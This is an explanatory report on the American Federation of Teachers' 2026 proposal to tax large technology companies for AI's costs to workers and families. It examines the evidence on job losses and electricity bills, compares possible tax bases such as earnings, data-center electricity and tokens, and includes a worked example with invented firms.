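# The American Federation of Teachers' 2026 "Big Tech Tax" Proposal

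## What the union proposed

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) is the second-largest teachers' union in the United States. Its roughly 1.8 million members include schoolteachers, classroom aides, university staff, government employees and nurses. On May 27, 2026, its president, Randi Weingarten, proposed a "tech tax" on the largest technology companies to make them pay for the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does to workers and families. In July, delegates to the union's convention adopted a longer version as union policy. Both versions are short, and neither has a tax rate, a list of companies or the text of a bill.

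### The speech of May 27

Weingarten once taught civics at a high school in Brooklyn and has led the AFT since 2008. She announced the tax at the National Press Club in Washington, in a speech mostly about classrooms. Weingarten, in *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on* (2026), argued that young people were "drowning in tech" and that schools should go back to books, projects and human teachers, though she said she was not calling for "an AI ban or a Chromebook bonfire". Her plan has ten points:

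1. No screens, including online tests, from prekindergarten through second grade, unless there is a compelling reason such as a student's special needs.
2. No AI tools for students in elementary school, supervision by educators in later grades, and a ban on "social companion" chatbots until at least age 16.
3. Schooling built around projects and hands-on work, with accountability rules to match.
4. A solid grounding in literacy, numeracy and civics.
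5. Attention to the well-being and basic needs of students and their families.
6. Protection for intellectual property and academic freedom, and a say for educators in how classrooms use technology.
7. A "gold standard" of safety and privacy that companies must meet before they can supply AI to schools.
8. An independent research consortium that takes no money from the industries it studies.
9. Adequate funding of education by the states and the federal government.
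10. A tech tax on Big Tech.

In point ten, a single sentence, Weingarten asked for a tax "on Big Tech's earnings and on some business operations", so that the companies pay their "fair share" for the damage the technology does to American families. Her one example of damage was workers who lose their jobs to AI. A few lines later she widened the tax: "The tax could be on earnings, some business operations, hardware or data processing." That day's press release, AFT's *‘Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On’* (2026), includes the first sentence but not the second, so it describes a narrower tax.

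Earnings, operations, hardware and data processing are four candidates for the tax base, meaning what a government taxes. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (2026), a Vanderbilt University paper by Ramzanali, sorts many more by what the tax falls on and who would pay it. They include data centers (buildings full of computers that store data or run software, including AI models), chips, personal data and the revenue of AI companies. The choice of base affects which companies would owe the tax. In business "earnings" usually means profit, so a company that spends more than it takes in would owe nothing under a tax on earnings but would still owe money under a tax on hardware.

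A tax on hardware or data processing would probably be an excise tax, which is a tax on a particular good or activity, usually charged per unit or as a share of the price. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) gives two current examples: an excise tax on the energy that data centers use, and a tax on tokens, the small units of text or other data that AI models process and that companies usually bill by.

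Whether the tax would achieve Weingarten's "fair share" depends on its incidence, meaning who bears the tax once prices, wages and profits have adjusted, rather than who sends in the payment. If a company owes a dollar on each unit of AI service it sells and raises its price by 60 cents, its customers, who may include school districts, bear 60 percent of the tax. The wording of point ten does not prevent companies from passing on the tax in this way.

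Point ten also contains no earmark, a legal rule that reserves a tax's revenue for a stated purpose. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that does tie its revenue to named uses, including housing construction, child care and elder care. Weingarten gave a reason for the tax, but that reason does not commit the revenue to any use. Point nine, on school funding, does not mention the tax. *In Pivot, Teachers Union Pitches 'Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On' Plan* (Jones and Beam, 2026) goes through the plan point by point and reports that schools would "presumably" receive some of the funding, a fair qualifier because the May text contained no firmer commitment.

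Point ten lacks most of the details a legislator would need to file it as a bill. Weingarten gave no tax rate and did not say how large a company would have to be to owe the tax. She did not define "Big Tech" or name the companies that would pay. The proposal included no bill text and no estimate of how much money the tax would raise. She also did not say which level of government should levy it, although point nine mentions both the states and the federal government.

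### From the speech to the July resolution

The wording changed over the next two months. Point ten of the plan's web page, AFT's *Devices Down. Eyes Up. Hands-On* (2026), is labeled "Accountability" and has a new title, a tech tax "to Pay for the Consequences of AI". It no longer mentions earnings or business operations, and instead proposes "a targeted tax to address what AI is doing to workers and families", naming no target more specific than Big Tech. In a June 21 column that referred readers to that page, *Devices-down, eyes-up, hands-on learning* (2026), Weingarten returned to taxing earnings alone and described the aim as compensating the country for a "tech takeover". By late June, the union had published four versions of the proposal: one taxed earnings, one taxed earnings and some operations, one offered a list of options that added hardware and data processing, and one specified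 no tax base.

The AFT holds a convention every two years, and in 2026 it met in Washington from July 16 to 19. Local unions, state federations and the union's executive council can submit resolutions. AFT's *2026 Committee Reports Volume One* (2026) lists the text that contains the tax as resolution 49, the first of three on AI before the Labor and the Economy Committee. Submissions closed on June 4, eight days after Weingarten's speech, so some version of the text existed by then, though delegates could still amend it. The AFT's convention bulletin (AFT, 2026) reported that delegates passed it on July 18, one of 17 resolutions they passed that day.

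AFT's resolution *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) commits the union to supporting a "substantial" tech tax on big technology companies, AI profits, large-scale automation systems, and "data-center operations". The word "substantial" is new, as are most of the items to be taxed. The resolution no longer names hardware, but "data-center operations" may still cover data processing. Unlike any earlier version of the proposal, it also lists uses for the money, with public education first.

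The new list of things to tax is harder to interpret than the old one because its first item is a kind of taxpayer and the other three are kinds of tax base. The sentence doesn't limit those three to technology companies. Taken literally, it could tax a retailer with automated warehouses or a bank that runs its own data center. The delegates may have meant to tax only the technology industry, but a drafter would need to ask them.

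Like the May text, the July resolution gives no rate beyond "substantial", no threshold, no named company, no revenue estimate and no bill. It also doesn't specify which level of government should impose the tax, although elsewhere in it the delegates asked for "federal, state and local" regulation of AI and for federal and state environmental standards. The wording would fit a campaign in Congress or in a single state capital.

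The tax was an item in the president's speech in May, but after July 18 it was a position that more than 3,000 delegates had directed the AFT to argue for. Its rank among the union's aims is less certain. On December 1, Weingarten called for a pause on the most dangerous AI development in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (2026) and referred back to the May speech. She summarized the union's work on AI as three aims: limits on screens and AI for students, protection of children's data, and training and a voice for educators. The tax was not among them, although she wrote that neither workers nor the community should bear the cost of the change.

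### How it became a "Big Tech tax"

The AFT calls the proposal a "tech tax" in the speech, the press release, the web page and the resolution. The name "Big Tech tax" came from the press. Weingarten had put "tech tax" and "Big Tech's earnings" side by side in one sentence, and journalists combined them in headlines on the day of the speech. *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans* (2026), by Sparks, uses the longer name in Education Week, a newspaper on American schools. *Randi Weingarten backs crackdown on classroom technology* (2026), from Chalkbeat, a nonprofit news service that also covers education, has "a tax on Big Tech" in its headline. The article describes a tax on the companies' earnings but doesn't mention their business operations.

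The press name shows who is supposed to pay more clearly than the union's "tech tax", which could also mean a tax on products such as laptops. But it makes the proposal sound more settled than it is. Sparks noted on the first day that it was unclear whether the tax would be limited to companies that develop AI. In July, Sparks wrote in *The American Federation of Teachers Has Outlined its Latest Priorities* (2026) that delegates had voted for "a tax on AI developers", a different group from the largest technology companies. A tax on AI developers could apply to a start-up with a few dozen employees, while a tax on the largest technology companies could apply to a firm for which AI is a minor part of the business.

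### The union's ties to the companies

Three of the companies that might owe the tax already give the union money: Microsoft, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of the Claude models). In July 2025 the AFT announced that it was partnering with them and the United Federation of Teachers, its New York City affiliate, on the National Academy for AI Instruction, a center in Manhattan that trains teachers to use AI. The academy had a budget of $23 million over five years and aimed to reach 400,000 educators, about a tenth of the country's teachers, at less than $60 each.

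Microsoft promised more than half of the money. Gecker's *Why OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic are funding millions in teacher training* (2025) put Microsoft's share at $12.5 million and Anthropic's at $500,000. OpenAI's *Working with 400,000 teachers to shape the future of AI in schools* (2025) put the company's contribution at $10 million, including $2 million in engineering help, computing access and other in-kind support. The grant was a small part of Microsoft's $4 billion program of AI training, research and free tools.

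The union sought the partnership. "We went to them," Weingarten told Gecker, explaining that no one else was offering to help. The terms give the union some protection. Educators design and lead the courses, which include tools from several companies, and the AFT owns the material. Weingarten said in May 2026 that the companies had kept their promise to stay out of the curriculum. Gecker pointed out that the companies still benefit because the training gives them a way into schools.

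This arrangement is in some tension with the plan. Point eight would bar industry money from research on AI in schools, while the Academy trains teachers with industry money. In July the delegates voted for both the tax and the Academy in the same resolution, which also committed the union to promote the Academy as a "trusted, educator-led initiative". The grants did not stop Weingarten from proposing the tax, and the two positions are compatible. A grant lasts only as long as the donor wishes, so a union that worries about depending on donors has a reason to prefer a tax.

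She does not seem to have raised the tax with the donors first. In the speech, she said that Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed "in principle" to the union's standards for AI in schools, the subject of point seven. Chalkbeat reported that Andrew Crook, an AFT spokesman, said afterwards that the agreement did not cover the tax and that the union had not asked the companies about it.

The negotiations that followed were about privacy. In September 2026, the AFT and Microsoft announced legally enforceable rules for AI in schools, including a ban on using student data to train AI models. Sparks's *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (2026) reported that talks with OpenAI and Anthropic on the same rules were ongoing. The union's announcement of the Microsoft agreement does not mention the tax.

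AFT members also have a stake in the industry through their retirement savings. On September 15 the union wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asking for an investigation of the AI sector's debt-financed expansion, which Weingarten called a threat to members' retirement security. If a tech tax lowered the companies' profits, their shareholders would bear part of it, including any pension funds that hold their shares.

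## Checking the case for the tax

The union has never set out its case step by step, but the May speech and the July resolution share an argument with three premises:

1. AI imposes costs on workers, households and the environment.
2. Those who profit from AI should pay those costs.
3. A tax on large technology companies reaches those who profit.

The case for the tax depends on all three claims. Someone who accepts that people lose their jobs because of AI, and that somebody should compensate them, can still think the employers who cut the jobs should pay.

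### The 16,000 jobs

In the speech, Weingarten asked who would pay for the disruption, and her first suggestion was "the 16,000 workers estimated to lose their jobs each month". She did not say whose estimate this was, but it matches one that Goldman Sachs economists had released about seven weeks earlier. According to Goldman Sachs' *The Jobs AI Is Likely to Boost* (2026), the economist Elsie Peng estimated that AI had reduced monthly US payroll growth by roughly 16,000 jobs over the previous year and raised the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage point.

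Peng started with a score for how far AI could displace workers in each occupation. She combined it with an index by International Monetary Fund economists of how well AI complements workers by doing some of their tasks while leaving those that need judgment, creativity or physical presence. Insurance claims clerks and bill collectors were among the easiest to replace. Education workers, the core of the AFT's membership, were among those AI was most likely to help. Peng then inferred the effect on jobs from a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one quantity moves with another. In *AI is cutting 16,000 U.S. jobs a month*, an article for the business magazine Fortune, Lichtenberg (2026) reported her estimates that AI removed about 25,000 jobs a month by replacing workers and added about 9,000 by assisting them, a net loss of 16,000.

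Weingarten's wording changed what the figure means. Payroll growth slows when companies leave vacancies open as well as when they fire people, so 16,000 fewer jobs does not mean that 16,000 people lost their jobs. Peng also thought the true overall effect was probably smaller, because her method did not fully capture hiring for data center construction or the extra demand that higher productivity creates.

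Two days after the speech, Goldman cut its net figure to about 11,000. Lichtenberg reported in *Gen Z is losing the most in the AI economy* (2026) that the change came from data center construction, which was adding roughly 9,000 jobs a month. The cut did not reflect a slowdown of AI in offices. The construction jobs go to electricians and builders, and most end when the building opens, so they do little for an unemployed claims clerk. If the tax is meant to compensate the people AI replaces, the 25,000 figure is arguably more relevant, and Weingarten could have made a stronger claim by citing it and describing it correctly.

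### Job losses in the autumn data

The most direct count of AI job losses adds up the layoffs that companies themselves attribute to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives Goldman's total as 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026. That averages about 5,000 a month, less than a third of the number in the speech. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers blamed AI for a record 38,579 cuts in May, the month of the speech, but only 1,265 in October, the lowest figure of the year. Employers choose which reason to give, so part of the change may reflect what they thought investors and the public wanted to hear. The count also leaves out jobs that companies decide not to fill.

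Several researchers have found most of the harm in hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak 2026), a November commentary from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, showed that unemployment had risen more since late 2022 in occupations more exposed to AI, especially among the young. Workers in those occupations were taking longer to find new jobs, but they were not losing jobs at a faster rate. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) used payroll records covering millions of workers through June to compare 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations with others of the same age in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was 19 percent below where it would have been had it kept pace with the less exposed group. The paper found no such gap among experienced workers and no sign of displacement across the economy.

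In late November, *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) described a much larger estimate from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study the workforce. They estimated that white-collar employment was 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, but warned that high interest rates and the unwinding of a pandemic hiring boom could explain part of the shortfall. Because the shortfall reflects the combined effect of all changes since 2019, it is weak evidence about the effect of AI.

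Other economists have looked for an effect and found little. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) used government survey data from June through August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. The result held when they added people who wanted a job but were not officially counted as unemployed. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) called the labor market effects so far "small and somewhat mixed" and thought most of the transition was still to come.

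These findings conflict less than they seem to. Fairlie and Wu measured whether graduates had work at all, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured employment in particular occupations. A graduate who can't find programming work and takes a job in a shop lowers the number of young programmers without raising unemployment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also acknowledge that the 19 percent gap shrinks when they control for education, that some of the divergence began before generative AI, and that the gap is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. They present it as an early indicator, not proof that AI is the cause.

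The evidence supports a narrower claim than the one in the speech. AI is probably making it harder for young people to get started in some office occupations, but its effect on national employment is still small. The union's best reply is that the larger losses are still ahead. Goldman's Joseph Briggs expects AI to displace as many as one in 11 workers, and he found that companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). The labor market was already weak in the autumn, with payrolls down by 6,000 in November when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000. On that view, a legislature that waits for clear proof of displacement would be writing its tax during a recession. But a forecast better justifies preparing a tax, perhaps one that starts when displacement reaches a set level, than charging companies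 now for losses that have not happened.

### Electricity bills and the environment

After the 16,000 workers, Weingarten named retirees "whose spiking energy bills eat up more of their fixed incomes". Data centers can raise a household's bill in two ways. They compete with households for electricity, which pushes up its wholesale price. They also need new power lines and equipment, and utilities recover the cost from their customers.

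Estimates of data centers' average effect on electricity prices are modest. Researchers at Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania linked data centers added between 2020 and 2025 to increases of $1.70 per megawatt-hour in residential prices and $5.40 in industrial prices in the areas they studied, according to Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026). A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $1.50 more each month. An MIT working paper estimates a larger increase of 2.1 percent in US residential rates, according to EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At the preliminary July 2026 price of 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds a little over $3 to the same household's monthly bill.

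The strongest evidence for the union's case concerns who pays for the grid. Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University studied four major US power grids and estimated that data center growth led to $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs in 2025. Data centers paid 38 percent of that, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026), a blog's summary of the university's announcement. The other $5.13 billion fell largely on residents. Spread evenly over the roughly 130 million US households, it would be about $40 each for the year, close to the MIT estimate. But lower-income and rural households bore a disproportionate share, as CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reported, and data centers raised wholesale prices by almost 20 percent in the southern San Francisco Bay Area.

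"Spiking" therefore overstates the effect data centers have had on the typical household. The effect is larger for some households, often those least able to pay. The burden may also grow, since Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projects that data centers could use 11.8 percent of US electricity by 2030.

Even so, a tech tax would address the problem only indirectly. Utility regulators can require data centers to pay for the lines and equipment they need, which would keep the cost off other customers' bills. A tax on a technology company's earnings would leave the retiree's bill unchanged unless the government returned some of the money to customers, and help with energy bills is not among the uses that the AFT's delegates listed in July.

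The same problem arises with the environmental harms in the speech: toxic waste, greenhouse gas emissions, strain on the grid and water shortages. Weingarten gave no amounts for these. A charge on each ton of carbon or gallon of water would give a company a reason to emit or use less, while a tax on its profits would be the same whether its data centers ran on coal or wind. Ramzanali includes an emissions tax and a water fee among the ways to tax data centers. In the July resolution, the delegates treated environmental damage mainly as a matter for regulation and demanded enforceable limits on emissions, water and energy use.

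### Paying for damage and sharing the gains

The premise that those who profit should pay combines two ideas about fairness: that whoever causes damage should pay for it, and that the public helped create the technology and should share in what it earns. In May, Weingarten relied mostly on the first idea, although she added that the companies can afford the tax. In the July resolution, delegates used both. They objected to companies leaving the costs of disruption to workers and communities, and wrote that "taxpayer-funded research and publicly educated workers" had played a central role in building AI.

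The damage argument works well for pollution. A data center that emits exhaust harms neighbors who have no part in its business, and unless someone charges for the harm, the owner has no financial reason to limit it. Job losses are a harder case. Supermarkets put grocers out of business and spreadsheets replaced bookkeeping clerks, and governments did not charge the inventors for those losses. Most economists treat such losses differently from pollution because the worker's loss is matched by lower prices or higher profits for others, which leaves no waste for a tax to correct.

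Defenders of the tax can reply that a change may be efficient and still be unfair. The gains from AI are spread over many people, while the losses fall heavily on a few who did nothing wrong. *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's economists found displaced workers take about five weeks longer to find a new job, with the greatest harm to those aged 35 and over. If the gains exceed the losses, the winners can compensate the losers and still be better off. That is a good argument for compensation, but a weaker one for collecting the money only from technology companies, because the winners also include employers, shareholders in other industries and customers who pay less.

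The argument for sharing the gains would justify a tax even if AI created more jobs than it destroyed. But it also applies to far more than AI. Drug companies and farms rely on public research too, and nearly every employer relies on public schools. Governments already collect a return on that support through general taxes on profits and income, so the AFT needs a reason to tax the technology companies more.

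The best available reason for the tax is that AI and big tech companies currently pay little federal income tax. The leading AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, according to Ramzanali. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia make large profits but received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group cited by Ramzanali, calculated effective federal tax rates of 1.4 percent for Amazon, 2.4 percent for Microsoft, 3.6 percent for Meta and 7.9 percent for Alphabet, against a standard rate of 21 percent.

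Part of the difference is timing. A rule called bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the whole cost of equipment in the year it buys it instead of over several years. A company that is building heavily therefore pays much less tax now and has fewer deductions later, but it can put off the tax for a long time if it keeps expanding.

These low rates could equally justify a new tax or an end to the tax breaks. AI Now Institute, a research and advocacy group critical of the industry, argues for ending the breaks in *Repeal Tax Subsidies Given to AI Firms and Data Center Speculators*. It wants Congress to repeal bonus depreciation for data center equipment and to bar states and cities from exempting data centers from sales and property taxes. It points out that schools depend heavily on property taxes, so local exemptions can cost them money. Ending those exemptions may be a quicker way for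 a teachers' union to get more money into schools than a new federal tax, whose revenue Congress could spend on anything.

The two ideas also lead to different amounts. If the tax is compensation for damage, someone has to measure the damage, and the tax should shrink if the harm does. If it is the public's share of the gains, it should grow with profits and could continue indefinitely. The delegates' word "substantial" fits a share of the gains better than the damage researchers have so far been able to measure.

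### Employers or technology companies

Suppose a bank buys AI software and stops hiring claims clerks. The software company earns a fee, and the bank saves the wages it would have paid them. If the savings are much larger than the fee, the bank benefits most, but a tax on Big Tech would not apply to it.

Some evidence suggests that employers do keep much of the gain. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring their exposure to AI from records of what people did with Anthropic's Claude. In the most exposed occupations, real wage growth fell by 6.7 percent after 2023, with no detectable effect on employment. The decline was greatest among low earners. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, concluded that companies were taking the gains from AI by holding down pay, which cost workers at least $28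 billion a year. That is about $4,800 for each of the 5.8 million workers they counted as affected.

Their conclusion is open to dispute because Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the opposite, that employers adjusted how many people they employed and not base pay. The studies use different data and measures of exposure, and neither establishes how the gains are divided between the companies that sell AI and those that use it. But in both accounts, the employer makes the decision that hurts the worker, either to hire fewer people or to pay less.

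A tax on employers is the obvious alternative. Ramzanali describes several such taxes, including one on layoffs and a surcharge for companies that displace workers. In a June 2026 survey by the advocacy group Working Families Power, 69 percent of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI and using the money to help workers.

A tax on jobs replaced by AI would be hard to administer because the tax authority would have to know which jobs those were. The number of cuts that employers blamed on AI collapsed between May and October, even though their answers had no effect on their taxes. Few employers would blame AI if they had to pay for doing so. A tax on all layoffs would avoid that problem, but it would also apply to a factory that lost a customer, and it would make companies more cautious about hiring. It would not address the harm that the best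 evidence points to, which is companies not hiring graduates, because they would owe no layoff tax on people they never hired.

Large technology companies are easier to find because there are few of them, they publish audited accounts, and most AI use passes through their models, chips or data centers. A tax on these companies could reach employers indirectly through higher prices, though that would weaken the union's claim that Big Tech was paying. The case for taxing the sellers is largely practical, because a government can collect from them even though others also profit and may profit more from a given lost job.

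### A tax on AI or on profits in general

A broader tax on profits or capital would apply to the bank as well as its software supplier. Lawmakers would not have to define AI or Big Tech, and savings from AI would not be taxed more heavily than the same savings from older software or from moving work abroad. A broader tax also fits the claim that the public deserves a share of the gains, since that claim applies to much more than AI.

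Ramzanali adds a reason for general tax reform that applies even if no one is at fault. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, such as income and payroll taxes, and the United States taxes capital more lightly. If AI shifts income from wages to profits, the money for public services could shrink even as the economy grows. The AFT, whose members mostly work in the public sector, has good reason to worry about that. A narrow tax on a few companies would replace only part of the lost revenue.

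Economists who have studied the problem tend to prefer changing the general tax system. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo argued in a 2020 paper, which Ramzanali cites, that the US tax code encourages automation by taxing equipment and software much less than labor. They preferred to narrow that gap across the economy, and saw a tax on automation itself as the second-best option if the general rates could not change. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, whose work is Ramzanali's source for the three-quarters figure, favor shifting toward consumption taxes as wages shrink, and taxing AI systems themselves only once machines produce most of the economy's output. A shift to consumption taxes would disappoint the AFT, because households pay them.

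Gene Sperling, who advised Presidents Clinton, Obama and Biden, has focused on how to spend the money. Irwin and Brown reported that he wants governments to use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services rather than to make cash payments to people who have lost work. His proposal is close to the AFT's aims, but either a general tax or a tax on Big Tech could fund it.

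A tax aimed at AI has the clearest advantage over a broader tax when the harm is specific to AI or its infrastructure, such as a data center's emissions or its unpaid share of grid costs. It may also be easier to pass than a rewrite of the corporate tax code, since it would affect fewer companies. In the same July resolution, AFT delegates separately backed "progressive taxation" to reduce inequality, so the union could still support higher taxes on all large corporations or wealthy individuals if Congress finds a tech tax too hard to write.

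## Choosing who pays and what is taxed

A legislature that prefers a narrow tax must still decide what to tax, and that choice largely determines which companies pay. Weingarten's speech and the July resolution together offered six options. Under a tax on data processing, one of the six, the company that owes the most could be one that has never made a profit.

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, distinguish between the taxpayer, who legally owes a tax, and the remitter, who sends the money to the government. With an ordinary sales tax, the shopper owes the tax and the shop remits it. A chatbot's answer may depend on a chip maker, a data center owner, a cloud company that rents out computers, the developer of the model and another company that used the model to build the chatbot. A legislature could assign either role to any of them.

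Ramzanali lists 34 taxes without recommending any over the others. Ten are on data centers, ten on AI companies and their products, four on automation, three on data and two on chips, and the other five are general tax reforms. The table matches the union's wording with the nearest entries on the list.

| What the union named | Nearest entries on the Vanderbilt list | Who pays, according to the list |
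|---|---|---|
| Earnings | Corporate income tax increases | Businesses |
| Business or data-center operations | Taxes on a data center's electricity, water, emissions, property or gross receipts | Data center operators, owners and investors; cloud providers |
| Hardware | Computer equipment tax; AI chip tariff or export fee | Data center operators; chip importers and exporters |
| Data processing | Token tax; cloud computing tax | AI companies and their business customers; cloud providers |
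| AI-driven profits | Windfall profits tax | AI companies and their business customers |
| Large-scale automation systems | Robot tax | Employers |

None of the 34 specifically taxes large technology companies, so whichever base a drafter picks, they would need a separate rule to limit the tax to Big Tech.

### A worked example

The companies and rates in this example are invented. Firm A is an established technology company that makes a large profit, runs its own data centers and buys the computers for them. Firm B develops AI models, loses money and rents all its computers, but its models process more tokens than Firm A's. A quadrillion is a thousand trillion.

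| Tax base | Rate | Firm A has | Firm A owes | Firm B has | Firm B owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | 3% | $100 billion | $3 billion | A loss | $0 |
| Electricity | 1 cent per kWh | 10 billion kWh | $100 million | None in its own name | $0 |
| Hardware purchases | 2% | $80 billion | $1.6 billion | None | $0 |
| Tokens | 10 cents per million | 2 quadrillion | $200 million | 5 quadrillion | $500 million |

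Firm B owes nothing on profit, electricity or hardware, but on tokens it owes two and a half times as much as Firm A.

To collect $3 billion from Firm A through an electricity tax, a government would have to charge 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, well above the roughly 18 cents American households pay for the power itself. Collecting the same amount through a token tax would require a rate of $1.50 per million tokens, and Firm B would then owe $7.5 billion. Lawmakers are considering an electricity tax of about 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which would raise a modest amount. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that a House bill with that rate, for data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity, would raise a projected $1.76 billion a year. That implies about 176 billion taxable kilowatt-hours nationwide.

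Firm B's zeros are what it legally owes, but it may still bear some of the cost. Suppose the computers it rents use 8 billion kilowatt-hours. Their owner would owe $80 million in tax. If the rental contract lets the owner pass on three-quarters of any new tax, Firm B would pay $60 million more in rent.

### Earnings

A tax on earnings applies to a company's revenue minus the costs that the law allows it to deduct. The company calculates and pays the tax itself, as it already does with the corporate income tax, so the government needs no new collection system. But a company has more than one profit figure, so the law must specify which one to tax.

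Suppose Firm A spreads the $80 billion cost of its hardware over five years in the accounts it shows shareholders. It deducts $16 billion this year, which leaves its $100 billion profit. On its tax return, bonus depreciation would let it deduct the whole $80 billion this year. Ignoring equipment from earlier years, its taxable profit would be $36 billion, and a 3 percent tax would raise $1.08 billion instead of $3 billion. A drafter who wants the larger sum has to tax the profit that companies report to shareholders or deny them the faster deduction.

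Companies can also move profit abroad. A parent company can transfer ownership of its software to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and then pay the subsidiary to use it, which lowers the profit the parent reports at home. In *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026) consider this the most important kind of corporate tax avoidance. They note that technology companies have long done it aggressively, and they expect AI companies to follow. If Firm A moved $30 billion this way, it would save $900 million in the invented tax and up to $6.3 billion in the ordinary 21 percent tax, so the invented tax would add only a little to the existing incentive. Wamhoff and colleagues describe bills that would tax offshore profits when foreign governments tax them too lightly.

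Shareholders probably bear most of a tax on profit at first. A company already charging its most profitable price has no reason to change it when the government takes a share of the profit. Over time, the company may invest less, and workers and customers may then bear part of the cost.

That risk is smaller if the tax falls only on unusually high returns, which economists call rents. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, argue that a corporate income tax can target rents if deductions for depreciation and interest exempt the normal return on an investment. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the work.) Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, agree that taxing a true windfall would not discourage AI use, but warn that windfalls are hard to tax under the current system and that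 significant revenue could be years away.

Of the union's options, an earnings tax would be the hardest for large companies to pass on to customers, so it best fits the idea of a "fair share." But OpenAI and Anthropic would owe nothing until they become profitable, and past losses would then reduce their bills for some time unless the law barred companies from deducting them.

### AI-driven profits

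The July resolution's phrase "AI-driven profits" suggests a narrower version of the same tax, and applying it would require a figure that no company has to report. Firm A might sell advertising and use AI to decide who sees each ad. Its AI-driven profit could be the few billion dollars it makes from selling AI services, the extra advertising money that better targeting brings in, or the whole $100 billion.

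Faivre and Cen mention two ways to determine a company's profit from AI. A government could require companies to report the profit they attribute to AI or to put their AI work in a separate subsidiary with its own accounts. Both methods leave the company with a good deal of control, because it can describe a product as ordinary software and set the price at which the AI subsidiary sells to the rest of the group. If Firm A's subsidiary provides AI to the advertising business at cost, the subsidiary makes no profit and owes no tax, although the group's total profit before tax is unchanged.

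Tax authorities already police prices between related companies, usually by comparing them with the prices of similar sales between unrelated companies. That is hard when a company keeps its best model for its own use. A plain tax on the profits of large technology companies would avoid this problem, but it would also tax some profit that has nothing to do with AI.

### Data centers and other operations

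"Business operations" could mean almost anything a company does. The July wording, "data-center operations", is more specific, and Virginia already has a tax of this kind. Since July 1, 2026, it has charged data center operators 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour they use. According to *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (Wingfield, 2026), the utility generally adds the tax to the operator's bill and sends the money to the State Corporation Commission. An operator that generates its own power has to report how much it used and pay the tax directly.

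Electricity is an attractive tax base because utilities already meter it. Wamhoff and colleagues point out that a federal tax would need a way to handle on-site generation that no utility monitors. Virginia chose to tax that power too. According to the Uptime Institute, which advises data center operators, this stops operators from avoiding the charge by moving generation on site. But the state relies on operators' own reports for that part of the base.

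Virginia also caps the tax's revenue at $600 million a year and refunds any excess to operators in proportion to what each paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, collections reach the cap at about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours. Above that level, the industry's total tax after refunds stays the same as its electricity use grows, so the effective rate per kilowatt-hour falls.

Operators can respond to a tax by building elsewhere. This is a bigger worry for a state than for the federal government, since a neighboring state may have no such tax, although Faivre and Cen note that companies can also move computing abroad. Virginia gave operators a reason to stay by keeping its sales tax exemption for data center equipment. BDO's *Virginia Enacts Unprecedented Electricity Consumption Tax on Data Centers* cites a state estimate that the exemption saved data centers $1.9 billion in fiscal 2025, more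 than three times the most that the industry as a whole can owe in a year under the new electricity tax.

The operator is often a landlord. A note in the National Law Review advised owners, operators and tenants to factor the tax into their leases. The law requires power suppliers to list the tax as a separate item on the invoice, so a landlord can easily pass the exact amount on to a tenant. The tenant may be a cloud company that passes it on to its own customers. By the time the cost reaches an AI developer or a school district, it will be part of the general price of computing and no longer identifiable as a tax.

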